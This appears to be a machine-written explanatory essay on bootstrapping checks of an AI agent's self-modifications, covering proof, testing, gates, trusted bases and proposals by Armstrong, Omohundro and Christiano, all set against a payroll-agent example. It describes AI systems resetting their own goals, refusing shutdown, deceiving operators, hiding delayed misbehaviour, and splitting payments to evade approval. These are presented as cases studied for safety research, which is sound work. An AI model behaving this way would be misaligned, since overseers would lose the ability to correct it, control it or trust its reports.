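# Checking an AI Agent's Self-Modifications by Starting with Small, Safe Changes

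## Background: agents that change themselves and ways to check a change

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking in information about its surroundings and choosing an action. Most recent agents combine a large language model (a neural network that produces text, including code) with a scaffold, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Since all of this is software, an agent that can write files and run commands can often edit its own parts. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own code, tools, memory, weights or decision rules. The term also covers building a new agent to take over its work. The version that exists after the change is called the successor.

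Some self-modifications help and some do harm, and the two can look alike beforehand. One proposal is that the agent first make small changes that it can already check, such as adding a calculator, and then use the ability it gains to check riskier ones. Whether this works depends largely on what a check can establish, which varies with the part of the agent that has changed.

### What an agent can change in itself

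*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an architecture (which sets the flow of control), models, context (prompts and memory) and tools. A self-modification replaces one or more of these, and the survey's definition also requires the change to last and to affect later behaviour. A reminder to run the tests on today's task doesn't count, but adding that reminder to the agent's standing instructions does. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts current work under model, memory, tools and workflow. A finer list is more useful for safety, because goals and the procedure that judges changes need separate entries.

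| Part | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A separate program that the agent can call | The agent adds a calculator |
| Module | A part built into the agent | It replaces a planner that looks one step ahead with one that looks five steps ahead |
| Prompt | Standing written instructions to the model | It adds a line telling itself to run the tests before submitting code |
| Memory | Records that last from one task to the next | It stores a note that a certain database is slow on Mondays |
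| Scaffold code | The working loop around the model | It retries a failed command three times instead of once |
| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network, which training sets | It trains its model on its own corrected solutions |
| Goals | The measure of success that the agent pursues | It replaces "win the game" with "record a win" |
| Judging procedure | The rules that decide which changes to keep | It lowers the pass mark for future changes from 95 tests in 100 to 80 |

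*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that can change its own goal. The agent plays through a text interface, and its utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) rewards it for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace a move with a command that resets the utility function to the constant 1. The agent then has a perfect score whatever happens on the board, and all it has left to do is stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for an idealised agent that chooses optimally, the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and scores the resulting future by its current utility function. An agent that did this would give the reset a low score, because the modified agent would stop trying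 to win.

Self-modifications also differ in how far their effects reach. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add an instruction to its prompt, which changes how it does its tasks. It could also change the rule that selects its training examples so that it trains more often on corrected cases of missed tests, which affects every later round of training. Or it could change how it revises such selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. In each case, the standard for accepting a change stays fixed and outside the agent, so the agent can change how it produces modifications without changing how they are judged.

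### Proof, test and review

A checker is the program, test suite, model or person that examines a proposed change. It can use proofs, tests or reviews.

A proof shows, by logical steps from stated assumptions, that a program meets a specification, an exact description of what the program must do. Its advantage is that it covers every input. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) of about 8,700 lines of C code, proved that the code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. The proof rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It does not cover anything users may expect of the kernel that was left out of the properties proved.

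Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. It requires only some cases where the right answer is known, not a specification of the whole program. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that remark, points out an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses this method on a program that accepts or rejects self-modifications, checking its rules on all 72 inputs it can receive. But the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A calculator that multiplies two eight-digit numbers has about 10 quadrillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million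 a second would take about 300 years.

In a review, a person or another model reads the change and judges it. A reviewer may notice that the new code deletes its own logs, even if no specification forbids this and no test checks for it. But the reviewer may be tired or may not understand the code, and their approval guarantees nothing. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014), no single activity can guarantee quality, whether it is testing, correctness proofs or code review. The slides include programmer Donald Knuth's 1977 warning to beware of bugs in some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

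### The trusted base

As Knuth warned, a program can fail even when the proof of its correctness is valid. Every check rests on a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the check's results to be reliable. The term comes from computer security, where NIST defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. For a proof about a program, the trusted base usually includes the specification, the software that checks the proof, the compiler and the processor. For a test, it includes the answer key and the program that runs the tests, and for a review, it includes the reviewer.

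According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults can still occur in a proof's assumptions, but the proof reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a short list of specific items. A study of three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) shows how much those items matter. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the study's abstract, which reports that the researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), replying on the same mailing list, thought the abstract alone might mislead and added a further passage from the paper. The bugs were in parts that the proofs took on trust, namely the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the layer of code that connects the verified part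 to everything else. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols in more than eight months of work, which included a deliberate search for them.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker produces evidence about a change, and a gate is the rule that accepts or rejects the change based on that evidence. A gate makes a false acceptance when it accepts a harmful change, and a false rejection when it rejects one that would have helped.

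Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks in its field. A harmful change would lower the figure to 55% and a helpful change would raise it to 65%, but the gate can test each change on only 100 tasks. If it accepts any successor that solves more than 60 of them, it will accept the harmful change about 13% of the time and reject the helpful one about 17% of the time. Raising the threshold to more than 65 cuts false acceptance to about 2% but increases false rejection to about 54%. With a fixed amount of evidence, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. With 400 test tasks and a threshold of 60%, both errors fall to about 2%, but this requires four times as much testing. The calculation also assumes that harm lowers the test score. If the tests measure only tasks solved, a change that solves more tasks but also leaks passwords can pass at any threshold.

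*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a gate as a tradeoff between the risk of accepting a harmful update and the loss from refusing a useful one. Its example gate estimates how much better the successor performs, puts a margin of error around the estimate, and accepts the change only if the low end of that range is above zero. The paper also recommends checking each task separately, because an overall gain can hide tasks that the old version solved and the new one does not.

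*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives the two errors a standard notation. For the *n*th proposed change, δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is harmful, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is beneficial. The false rejection rate is 1 − TPRₙ. A gate that rejects every change has a δₙ of zero, but its TPRₙ is also zero, so the agent never improves.

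### Bootstrapping

Programmers have long used simple software to build better software, a practice called bootstrapping. One example is the compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, but then no compiler exists yet to translate the first version. They usually make a simple compiler by some other means and use it to translate a fuller one, which then translates its own source code. Tim Hart and Mike Levin did this for LISP at MIT in 1962. They ran their compiler inside an existing LISP interpreter, which executes source code directly, until the compiler could translate itself.

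GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes how GCC, a widely used free compiler, builds itself three times by default. The machine's existing compiler builds a first version of GCC, which builds a second, which builds a third. The first and second versions may differ in their machine code because different compilers produced them. The second and third should match exactly because GCC compiled both from the same source code. A difference between them means something has gone wrong, but a match shows only that the result is consistent. Both versions can still contain the same mistake from GCC's source code, or the same hidden code that a tampered compiler inserts into every compiler it builds.

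Bootstrapping can also shrink the trusted base. Guix, a version of the GNU/Linux operating system, used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs, which *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) describes as next to impossible to audit. Guix's developers replaced them with a 357-byte program that only turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. A person can compare this program with its source code byte by byte. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on through many steps until GCC and the rest of the system are built. Janneke counted more than 22,000 packages and build steps that depend on those 357 bytes. He also listed what people still had to take on trust, including a 25-megabyte program that runs the early steps, and left the Linux kernel as an open problem.

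### A running example

A compiler's task stays the same at every stage, and people write the source code of each version. A self-modifying agent writes its own next version, and the later changes may be of a quite different kind from the earlier ones. To keep the difference in view, imagine an agent that maintains a company's payroll software. It has a language model, a scaffold, a planner and a gate, and it makes these changes in order:

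1. **It adds a calculator.** This is a tool, and the agent can check it against sums with known answers. Nothing else in the agent has to change.
2. **It adds a code tester,** a tool that runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. The agent can use the calculator to work out what the right pay figures are.
3. **It adds a proof checker,** a tool that reads a formal proof and confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The agent can use the code tester to try it on valid proofs and on proofs with planted errors.
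4. **It rewrites its planner,** the module that breaks a job into steps and puts them in order. If someone states exactly that no plan may issue a payment without approval, the proof checker can confirm a proof that the new planner obeys. Nobody has an exact specification of a good plan, so much of the checking falls to tests and review.
5. **It rewrites its gate.** The old gate must judge its own replacement, and the replacement will then judge every later change. If the agent looks for a proof that the new gate reasons soundly, it runs into Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

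### Practice by late 2026

By late 2026 researchers had built agents that edit their own prompts, memory, tools, code and weights. *Masked Erosion* (2026) names several that rewrite their own code or scaffold, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps or discards rewritten versions of itself based on test results. Some systems also let an agent revise the procedure it uses to improve itself, and Pu and colleagues describe one called Hyperagents. People were still involved in most of this work, and Gao and colleagues describe self-modification without any human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm. Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of revised improvement procedures measured gains in ability more directly than they measured whether safety constraints had survived.

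## The argument for starting small, and who has proposed it

The payroll agent's list of changes starts with a calculator and ends with its own gate. Anyone who wants the agent to work through such a list in order, using what it gains from each change to check the next, relies on six premises:

1. Some useful changes are small enough to check reliably now.
2. The agent can justifiably trust the reasoning of its improved version.
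3. Success with small changes is evidence about larger ones.
4. Errors that get through do not build up.
5. The ability to check grows as fast as the changes become harder to check.
6. The checker stays sound while the agent changes, meaning that it goes on accepting only changes that deserve it.

If all six hold, the agent can work up from small changes to large ones, including some that neither it nor its developers could have checked at the start, and the chance that it ever accepts a harmful change stays low.

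### Why the conclusion needs all six

The argument resembles a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a starting case and then shows that if the claim holds for one case, it holds for the next. Premise 1 provides the starting case. The other premises support the step: if version *n* of the agent is trustworthy and can check the next change, then version *n* + 1 is trustworthy and can check the change after that. A proven mathematical step holds however many times it is repeated, but an agent that relies on tests and review can be wrong at any step, so the argument also needs a premise about errors.

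Premise 1 requires changes that are both useful and easy to check. Rewording a log message is easy to check but gives the agent no new ability. Retraining the agent's language model might give it many new abilities, but at the start the agent has no test that covers all the effects. The calculator meets both conditions, since the agent can test it on known sums and will need it for the code tester.

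Premise 2 matters as soon as the agent learns something that its earlier version could not have worked out. Suppose the successor runs its proof checker on a 10,000-line proof about the new planner and reports that every step is valid. The earlier version could not have checked that proof itself. Unless it had good reason to accept its successor's conclusions, it could only build successors whose conclusions it could re-check, and the agent's ability to check would never improve.

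Premise 3 is needed because an agent can measure how often its gate accepts bad changes only by using changes whose effects someone already knows, and those are mostly small. Developers can submit 200 calculators with planted faults and count how many the gate accepts. Nobody has 200 planners with known faults of every kind that a new planner might have, so the agent has to use the rate measured on calculators as an estimate for planners. A proof cannot replace the missing measurement without an exact specification of a good plan. Researchers also disagree about how much tests of a modified copy show about its later behaviour.

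Without premise 4, one mistake can spoil later checks. Suppose the calculator drops half a penny where the payroll rules round it up, and none of the test sums ends in half a penny. The code tester takes its expected answers from the calculator, so it rejects payroll programs that round correctly and accepts programs that share the calculator's fault.

Premise 5 compares two rates of growth. If each change were ten times as hard to check as the one before, but the agent's ability to check tripled each time, then after three changes the difficulty would have grown 1,000-fold and the ability 27-fold.

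Premise 6 is about whether the checker's verdicts are right, regardless of how large a change it can handle. A checker can be sound but weak, like a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs but can't check any longer than a page. It can also be powerful but unsound, like a model that reviews whole programs in seconds but passes one in ten of the harmful ones. An agent can also damage its checker without editing the checker's code. If the same language model writes and reviews the changes, retraining it to write better code also changes the reviewer.

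Some of these failures do more harm than others. If the agent correctly recognizes that it has nothing small to start with, no grounds for trusting a successor, or no way to keep up with harder changes, it can stop and lose only further improvement. The other failures are harder to notice, because an agent whose early successes mislead it, whose errors have built up, or whose checker has gone wrong will see its changes pass and keep modifying itself.

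### Armstrong's chain of AIs

In 2007 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper on how people might guide an AI far more intelligent than themselves, which he summarised for a mailing list in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). He granted that the idea of people guiding such an AI seems ridiculous, and proposed putting other AIs in between. People cannot tell whether the most capable AI is trustworthy, but they may be able to judge one only slightly more capable than they are. That AI can then assess a slightly more capable one, and so on. At each step, the new AI and the whole chain of less capable ones, down to the people, check that the new AI is trustworthy.

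Armstrong also proposed that the AI at the top of the chain predict what a moral system would lead to and that people judge the result, because he thought people are very bad at predicting such results but good at judging them. For instance, the AI might report that the rule "make lives as long as possible" would mean banning motorcycles and mountain climbing, and people could then reject the rule. People can judge a rule well only if the forecast is accurate, and they depend on the chain to ensure that the AI reports it honestly.

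Alex_Altair's *AGI Chaining*, an early version of a wiki entry on the paper, adds that each AI improves only a copy of itself. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The older AI stays at its own level so it can still communicate with its makers. A chain therefore keeps the version that others understood, which an agent would lose by overwriting its own code. This gives premise 6 some support because the old checker survives unchanged, though it may still be too weak to judge the copy.

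A later version of the entry, TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair's *AGI Chaining*, lists the ways Armstrong thought a chain could fail and what people should do in each case:

- If any AI in the chain claims to be untrustworthy, or another party claims that it is, the chain should gather diagnostic information and people should start again from scratch.
- If the chain passes its integrity checks but acts in an untrustworthy way, they should also start again.
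- If the chain refuses to shut down and can prevent people from forcing it to, they can only negotiate and hope for the best.
- If the chain keeps failing, or has reached a level of intelligence that claims the chain slows it down too much, people can accept that limit or accept an AI they cannot trust. They will at least have done some safe research.
- If the chain breaks invisibly, "we're probably doomed."

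Every response except the last depends on someone noticing the fault, so the proposal is weakest when a check fails and nobody knows. The chain also needs a trustworthy AI to start from, and building that AI may be as hard as the problem the chain is meant to solve.

Armstrong expected the chain to be slow as well. Each AI can improve on the one before only as far as its maker can still understand it, and supervision at every level takes time. Every restart has to begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. In Alex_Altair's version, there is a further delay because the top of the chain cannot act until the bottom consents. Suppose each AI could vouch for a successor at most 10% more capable than itself. A hundredfold gain would take 49 links, and a decision at the top would have to wait for consent to pass through all of them.

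TerminalAwareness and colleagues say the procedure has a large opportunity cost, partly because it is slow and partly because the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. For the second reason, Armstrong thought it unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future. He summarized the procedure as "both political and imperfect". It is political because the outcome depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it, and imperfect because he was looking for a very good result that did not kill anyone and did not expect to find the ideal one.

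### Omohundro's scaffolding strategy

Armstrong left open what would count as evidence that an AI is trustworthy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wanted mathematical proof. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, started from a dilemma: society will need protection against harmful autonomous systems, but designing that protection will probably take powerful autonomous systems, which bring dangers of their own. He compared the problem to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable and a half-built one is not, so ancient builders first made a wooden form, laid the stones over it and took the wood away once the arch could stand. (Scaffolding here means a temporary support, not the code around a language model.)

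In the strategy, people build a series of provably safe systems and use each to help build a more powerful, less restricted successor. The early systems model human values and forms of government, and construct proofs that more complex systems are safe. Omohundro thought people could develop powerful technology this way without significant risk along the path.

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) argued that an advanced AI must be safe and that people must have very strong grounds for believing so before they deploy it. He allowed that an AI that learned human morality from rewards might be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of it. He saw no path to that confidence except a rigorously correct argument for safety, which is a mathematical proof. As a precedent, he cited Intel, which wrote off $475 million over a faulty division circuit in its Pentium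 processor and then began to verify its hardware with formal methods.

Omohundro's proposal supports premise 1 well because the tight restrictions on his early systems make it simpler to specify what safety means for them. These systems run only on specified hardware, stay within their allotted resources, and do not copy themselves on their own initiative or improve themselves in uncontrolled ways. A rule such as "never use more than 8 gigabytes of memory" is exact enough to allow a proof that a system follows it.

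The later stages are less well supported. Omohundro conceded that safety properties are harder to specify for advanced systems that engage directly with the world, and he left his approaches to that problem for later. In 2013 he had also written that the process would need many new insights, including much more study of how to formalise human strengths and virtues. His early systems are supposed to help with this, but a proof about memory use gives little reason to think that a system has modelled human values correctly. The arch comparison obscures this difficulty, because a bad arch collapses as soon as builders remove the wooden form, whereas an AI freed from its restrictions may behave well for a long time before a fault shows.

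### Christiano's watchful predecessors

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the related question of how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably keep pursuing the same goal afterwards. He doubted that the problem needs special attention, because he thought people could safely leave it to an AI that reasons as well as they do.

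Christiano's argument concerns an agent A that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they can. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B. It scores outcomes with a utility function *U*, so it needs to estimate E[*U* | B exists], the average score it should expect if it builds B. He pointed out that this is an estimate like any other. If A does not predictably overestimate or underestimate other quantities, it will not do so here, and it will give B's existence the right weight in its decision. For example, if B also pursues *U*, A will correctly judge that building B tends to be good.

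The argument depends on A already having the right values and good judgement. It explains why such an agent would choose its successors well, but people still need some way to find out whether they have such an agent. Christiano relied on ordinary engineering for that. Earlier versions can watch their successors at work and confirm that the changes do what they should. Developers can deploy new systems in ways that make deception very hard to hide, and can even monitor the calculation a system would use to decide when deceiving people was worthwhile.

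He was most concerned about design errors that conceal themselves, but he thought them fairly easy to avoid because they are so specific. Such an error has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goals. Software faults usually come from situations nobody anticipated, and he thought one such situation was unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once.

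The strength of this protection depends on how much the supervisors differ. If each of three supervisors misses 5% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a given harmful change about once in 8,000 cases. If they all miss the same changes, the rate is one in 20. Versions of one agent inherit most of their code and training from one another, so they could plausibly share blind spots. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano argued that splitting a change into many small parts does not make failure overwhelmingly likely, because the failures of related changes are highly correlated. But correlated failures among supervisors would weaken the protection.

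Christiano also argued that an agent need not accept changes one at a time. It could save up improvements until together they would make it 30% more productive, then check and install them as a batch. At worst, it would work at its old speed between batches when it could have worked 1.3 times as fast, a loss of 23%. He calculated that about ten such batches would make the original design obsolete. For a change with only a small benefit, he thought the old system could easily supervise the new one from start to finish by considering its arguments and judging its output.

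On premise 2, Christiano compared an agent's trust in its own judgement to a person's trust in wise peers. The peers' views are evidence, sometimes strong, but new considerations can outweigh them. People trust themselves because they have seen themselves turn out right, not because of an axiom. He conceded that it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what form that knowledge would take.

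### Proposals that keep people at every step

Armstrong and Christiano rely on AI systems for much of the checking, and Omohundro has them construct the proofs. In two other proposals, people make the decision at each step, with help from the AI's growing abilities.

In 2016 a participant in an online discussion proposed a "tool AI bootstrapping process". A tool AI carries out a defined process that its users understand, as a search engine does, whereas an agent pursues a goal by whatever means it finds. The user would first have the tool improve its own code, much as a programmer might use a text editor to edit that editor's source code. The tool would then build a detailed model of the world, including what people mean by a good future, along with programs for browsing and explaining the model. Once people had found the part of the model that corresponds to universal flourishing, they would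 tell the tool to turn itself into an agent and pursue that flourishing.

The same author suggested a routine for checking each change to the tool. A person reads the proposed change and asks the tool to explain its choices. If the explanation is hard to follow, the next improvement goes to the module that writes explanations. For every change, the tool also produces new tests and a proof that the change does what the tool claims, and a separate theorem-proving module checks the proof. People would let the tool improve only while they could still understand it. The author thought that enough safeguards of this kind could probably make the process arbitrarily safe.

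The routine directly addresses premise 5, because it uses some of the agent's improvements to make people better at checking. Its weakness is that an explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Another participant described a search engine that optimises for its users' satisfaction. If it could predict how each user would verify an answer, it might return comforting falsehoods only where that user would never find out, and it would look perfectly reliable to that user. The proposer conceded that the distinction between tool and agent matters a great deal, and that a tool might accidentally change itself into enough of an agent to deceive its operator.

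*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a post from 2022, starts from a worse position, in which people have an extremely capable AI and do not know whether it is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals they intend. They keep it in a "box", a computer environment with no outside connections, and ask it for programs narrow and clear enough to verify. They may be able to trust such a program even though they do not trust the AI that wrote it. They then use the verified programs to help verify more complicated ones. The author hoped that this would become a feedback loop in which people gain more and more trustworthy abilities and can deal with the AI more safely.

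The post relies on some answers being harder to fake than others. An AI can easily write an essay that only looks right, but faking a proof of a mathematical conjecture is much harder. The author therefore suggests asking for a "solution-generator", a program that produces answers in one field, as well as the answer itself. The payroll company, for example, would ask for a program that calculates wages as well as this month's figures. It could read the code and run the program on three years of old payslips. It could also ask a separate copy of the AI, which does not know about the program, for the figures directly and compare the results. The author would have other AIs, and people where possible, write the same component independently to reveal differences between the versions.

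Checking a program against old payslips would not reveal that it was written to misbehave only after a date next year. Detecting that requires inspecting the code or using a proof, and a commenter on the post saw problems with both. Code may look to a human reader as if it does one thing while it does another, and an automatic checker may have a flaw that the AI can find and exploit. The commenter concluded that such measures make safety more likely but don't guarantee it, and thought that combining many of them in the right way could still be good. Machine-checkable proofs also require someone to write the right specification first, which the commenter thought was especially hard to delegate to an unfriendly AI.

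The author had anticipated some of this. The post is a dialogue with an imaginary friend, who objects that many techniques that each help a little do not show that the whole process is safe. The friend also notes that an AI can steer people's attention even by pointing out bugs. The author claims only to have an outline that, if followed faithfully, would bring the risk far below 50%, and would much prefer that the first such AI be aligned from the start.

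### Who does the checking

| Proposal | Who checks | What they check | What grows from step to step | What its author concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's chain | The new AI and all the lesser ones before it, down to people | Whether the AI is trustworthy and its moral system has acceptable results | The intelligence of the top AI | The outcome depends on people's decisions along the way and will not be ideal |
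| Omohundro's scaffolding | Earlier systems construct proofs, which have to convince people | Exact safety properties | The systems' power and their freedom from restrictions | Safety is harder to specify for systems that act in the world |
| Christiano's essay | Earlier versions, with ordinary tests and monitoring | Whether the successor works as intended and does not deceive | Efficiency and skill at designing AI | How an agent learns that a source is trustworthy is unclear |
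| Tool-AI proposal of 2016 | A person, with a theorem prover and tests | Every change to the tool's code, and the tool's reasons for it | The tool's abilities and its explanations | A tool may turn into an agent that deceives |
| *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* | People, with programs they have already verified | Narrow programs from an AI they do not trust | The range of programs that people can verify | The plan is an outline and some risk remains |

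Having people review every step makes premise 2 easier to satisfy. They do not have to trust the AI's reasoning, only the change or program they are reviewing and the tools they use to examine it. Premise 6 is also easier to satisfy, as long as the AI cannot alter those tools or manipulate the people who use them. But progress can go no faster than people can read and understand. A reviewer who spends two hours on each change gets through 20 in a 40-hour week. If the payroll agent proposes 200 changes a week, the company needs ten reviewers to keep up.

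An agent that checks its own changes avoids this limit on speed, but it depends on harder versions of the two premises. It must have good reason to trust a successor that can reason in ways it cannot, and its checker must remain sound through changes that no person examines. Armstrong's chain falls between these arrangements, since people assess the first AI directly and every later one through intermediaries. Omohundro's proofs are another compromise. A person can rely on a proof about a system without understanding the whole system, but still has to read the property it establishes and decide whether it is the right one.

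## What makes a change small or safe

Premise 1 requires useful changes that are small enough to check reliably now, but the proposals define "small" differently. Armstrong wanted each AI to be only slightly more capable than the one before. The 2016 tool-AI proposal called for code changes that a person could read and follow. A change can meet the second standard but not the first, since a few readable lines can give an agent access to the company's bank account.

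### Five measures of smallness

At least five measures are easy to confuse:

- Size of the edit: how many lines of code, words of text or weights differ between the agent and its successor.
- Reach: how many parts of the agent use the changed part, directly or through other parts.
- Change in behaviour: how often, and how much, the successor acts differently in the same situation.
- Reversibility: how fully restoring the old version would undo the effects.
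- Gain in capability: what the successor can do that the old version could not.

An agent can measure the size of an edit exactly by comparing files, before it runs any new code. It can often trace the edit's reach from the code as well. The other three properties matter more for safety, but the agent has to predict them or run the successor to find out.

A one-character change to code, such as a flipped sign, can reverse what a system learns to do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training that rewarded a language model for text with positive sentiment and penalised it for drifting too far from natural language. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language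 while training pushed it towards the most negative sentiment possible, which the researchers called "maximally bad output".

An edit can also be huge and change nothing at first. Suppose the payroll agent installs a 200,000-line library for reading spreadsheets. If installation only copies files, the agent behaves as before until one of its parts calls the library. Tests on the day of installation run none of the new code, so they can't show that it is safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and offered the 371 resulting samples to agents looking for new tools. The agent that refused most often refused only 7.28% of the time. Explicitly telling it to assess each project's safety first raised that rate to 69.0%.

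The amount of training data is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested this on a reward model, which acts as a checker by scoring other models' answers during their training. It reports that training the reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers that taught harmful preferences in one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others. The researchers chose harmful data deliberately, so the result shows how widely a small update can change behaviour, but not how often ordinary updates have such wide effects.

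A change that is small in other ways can still add a capability or be irreversible. Storing the bank password in the agent's settings gives it a major new ability without changing what it does today. A one-line command that deletes the only backup of the payroll records adds no ability, but nobody can undo it.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the five measures to changes the payroll agent might make. A skill here is a procedure, usually code, that the agent writes for one task and saves to reuse in other tasks.

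| Change | Size of the edit | Reach | Change in behaviour | Reversibility | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | About 100 lines | Parts that call it | Arithmetic only | High, except for payments already made | Small |
| Stored memory | One sentence | Every task that retrieves it | None at first, possibly large later | Easy to delete, but copied lessons may remain | Usually small |
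| Reusable skill | A page of code | Every task that reuses it | Depends on the new task | Easy to delete, but its results may remain | Moderate |
| Faster search routine | A few hundred lines | The planner and whatever carries out its plans | None if it finds the same plans, large if it searches further | High, except for plans already carried out | Possibly large |
| Weight update | Up to billions of numbers | Everything the model does | Hard to predict | High only if the agent kept the old weights | Small to large |
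| Lower pass mark in the gate | One number | Every later change | None on today's tasks | Restoring the number leaves the accepted changes in place | None at first |

The calculator comes closest to being small on every measure, especially if it only receives and returns numbers and has no access to files or the network. A conservative extension is an addition that leaves everything the old system did unchanged. The calculator meets that definition only if the agent keeps using its old method for its old tasks. If the calculator takes over sums that the language model used to do, pay figures will change wherever the model made mistakes.

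A stored memory is a smaller edit, but it affects more of an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of programming tasks, then put the summaries in its prompt. The agent's weights stayed the same, but its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent, in a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Checking whether the memory was true would not have caught the problem, because the customer really had given the high rating.

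In a related test, models with no stored memories made none of the unsafe choices, so deleting a bad memory may restore the old behaviour. But the agent may already have copied the lesson elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between allowing an agent to store an item and allowing that item to influence later decisions. The record "The customer liked the refund" is harmless until the agent turns it into the rule "offer refunds". The survey found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has since built on a bad update.

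Much of the risk of a reusable skill comes from the later tasks it is used for. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking a harmless archive and then one that might contain a path leading outside the chosen folder. Across eight models and 25 cases, an AI judge rated the agents' conduct in the second task unsafe an average of 65.5% of the time. The saved tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it without the necessary precautions, so even a perfect check of the tool alone would have missed nearly half of the unsafe results. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

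A faster search routine changes only the agent's speed if it stops at the same plan as before. If the planner uses the saved time to search further, it will reach plans that the old version never considered. Suppose any payment above £10,000 needs approval, which takes a day. A planner that examines 100,000 plans may find and choose an option that it might miss after only 1,000, such as splitting a £15,000 payment in two to avoid the delay. Shao and colleagues saw a related effect when they let a system optimise its own workflow for coding tasks over 20 rounds. The resulting workflow looked harmless because it only wrote three solutions and selected one, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one example the researchers examined, the selection step favoured a working malicious program over a simulation of one.

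Weight updates are the least predictable of the ordinary changes. Shao and colleagues let two models train for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models set themselves, and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and they found that this could happen even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Restoring the old weights would undo the harm but also discard whatever the model had learned.

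These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for later models may differ. The results are still evidence against assuming that a new tool or memory is safe because the edit is short. Premise 1 is best supported when developers can limit what a change affects, as they can with a program that only receives and returns numbers.

### Changing a policy and changing a goal

None of the five measures shows whether a change affects the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues draw this distinction by separating policy modifications from utility modifications. A policy is the rule that selects the agent's next action based on everything it has done and observed. A policy modification replaces that rule but keeps the utility function, which scores outcomes, as when the payroll agent starts to process urgent payments first. A utility modification replaces the utility function, so later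 versions act differently because they pursue a different goal.

Changing an agent's goal and changing its policy can have the same effect. Any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever that policy does, so an agent can get the effect of any new policy by editing its goal. A rewritten policy can also make an agent act as though it had a new goal, so checking only changes to the file containing the goal gives limited protection.

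Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate a modification:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, like the chess program that reset its own utility function.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current goal but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now. It sees no difference between modifying itself and staying as it is, so it may make a harmful change by accident.
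- A realistic agent uses its current goal and predicts what the modified agent would do, so it would refuse the reset.

The realistic agent values an action by the formula Q = E[*u* + γ*V*′]. E is the average over possible outcomes, and *u* is the score that the current utility function gives the next step. *V*′ is the value that the same function gives to everything the agent would do afterwards under its modified policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

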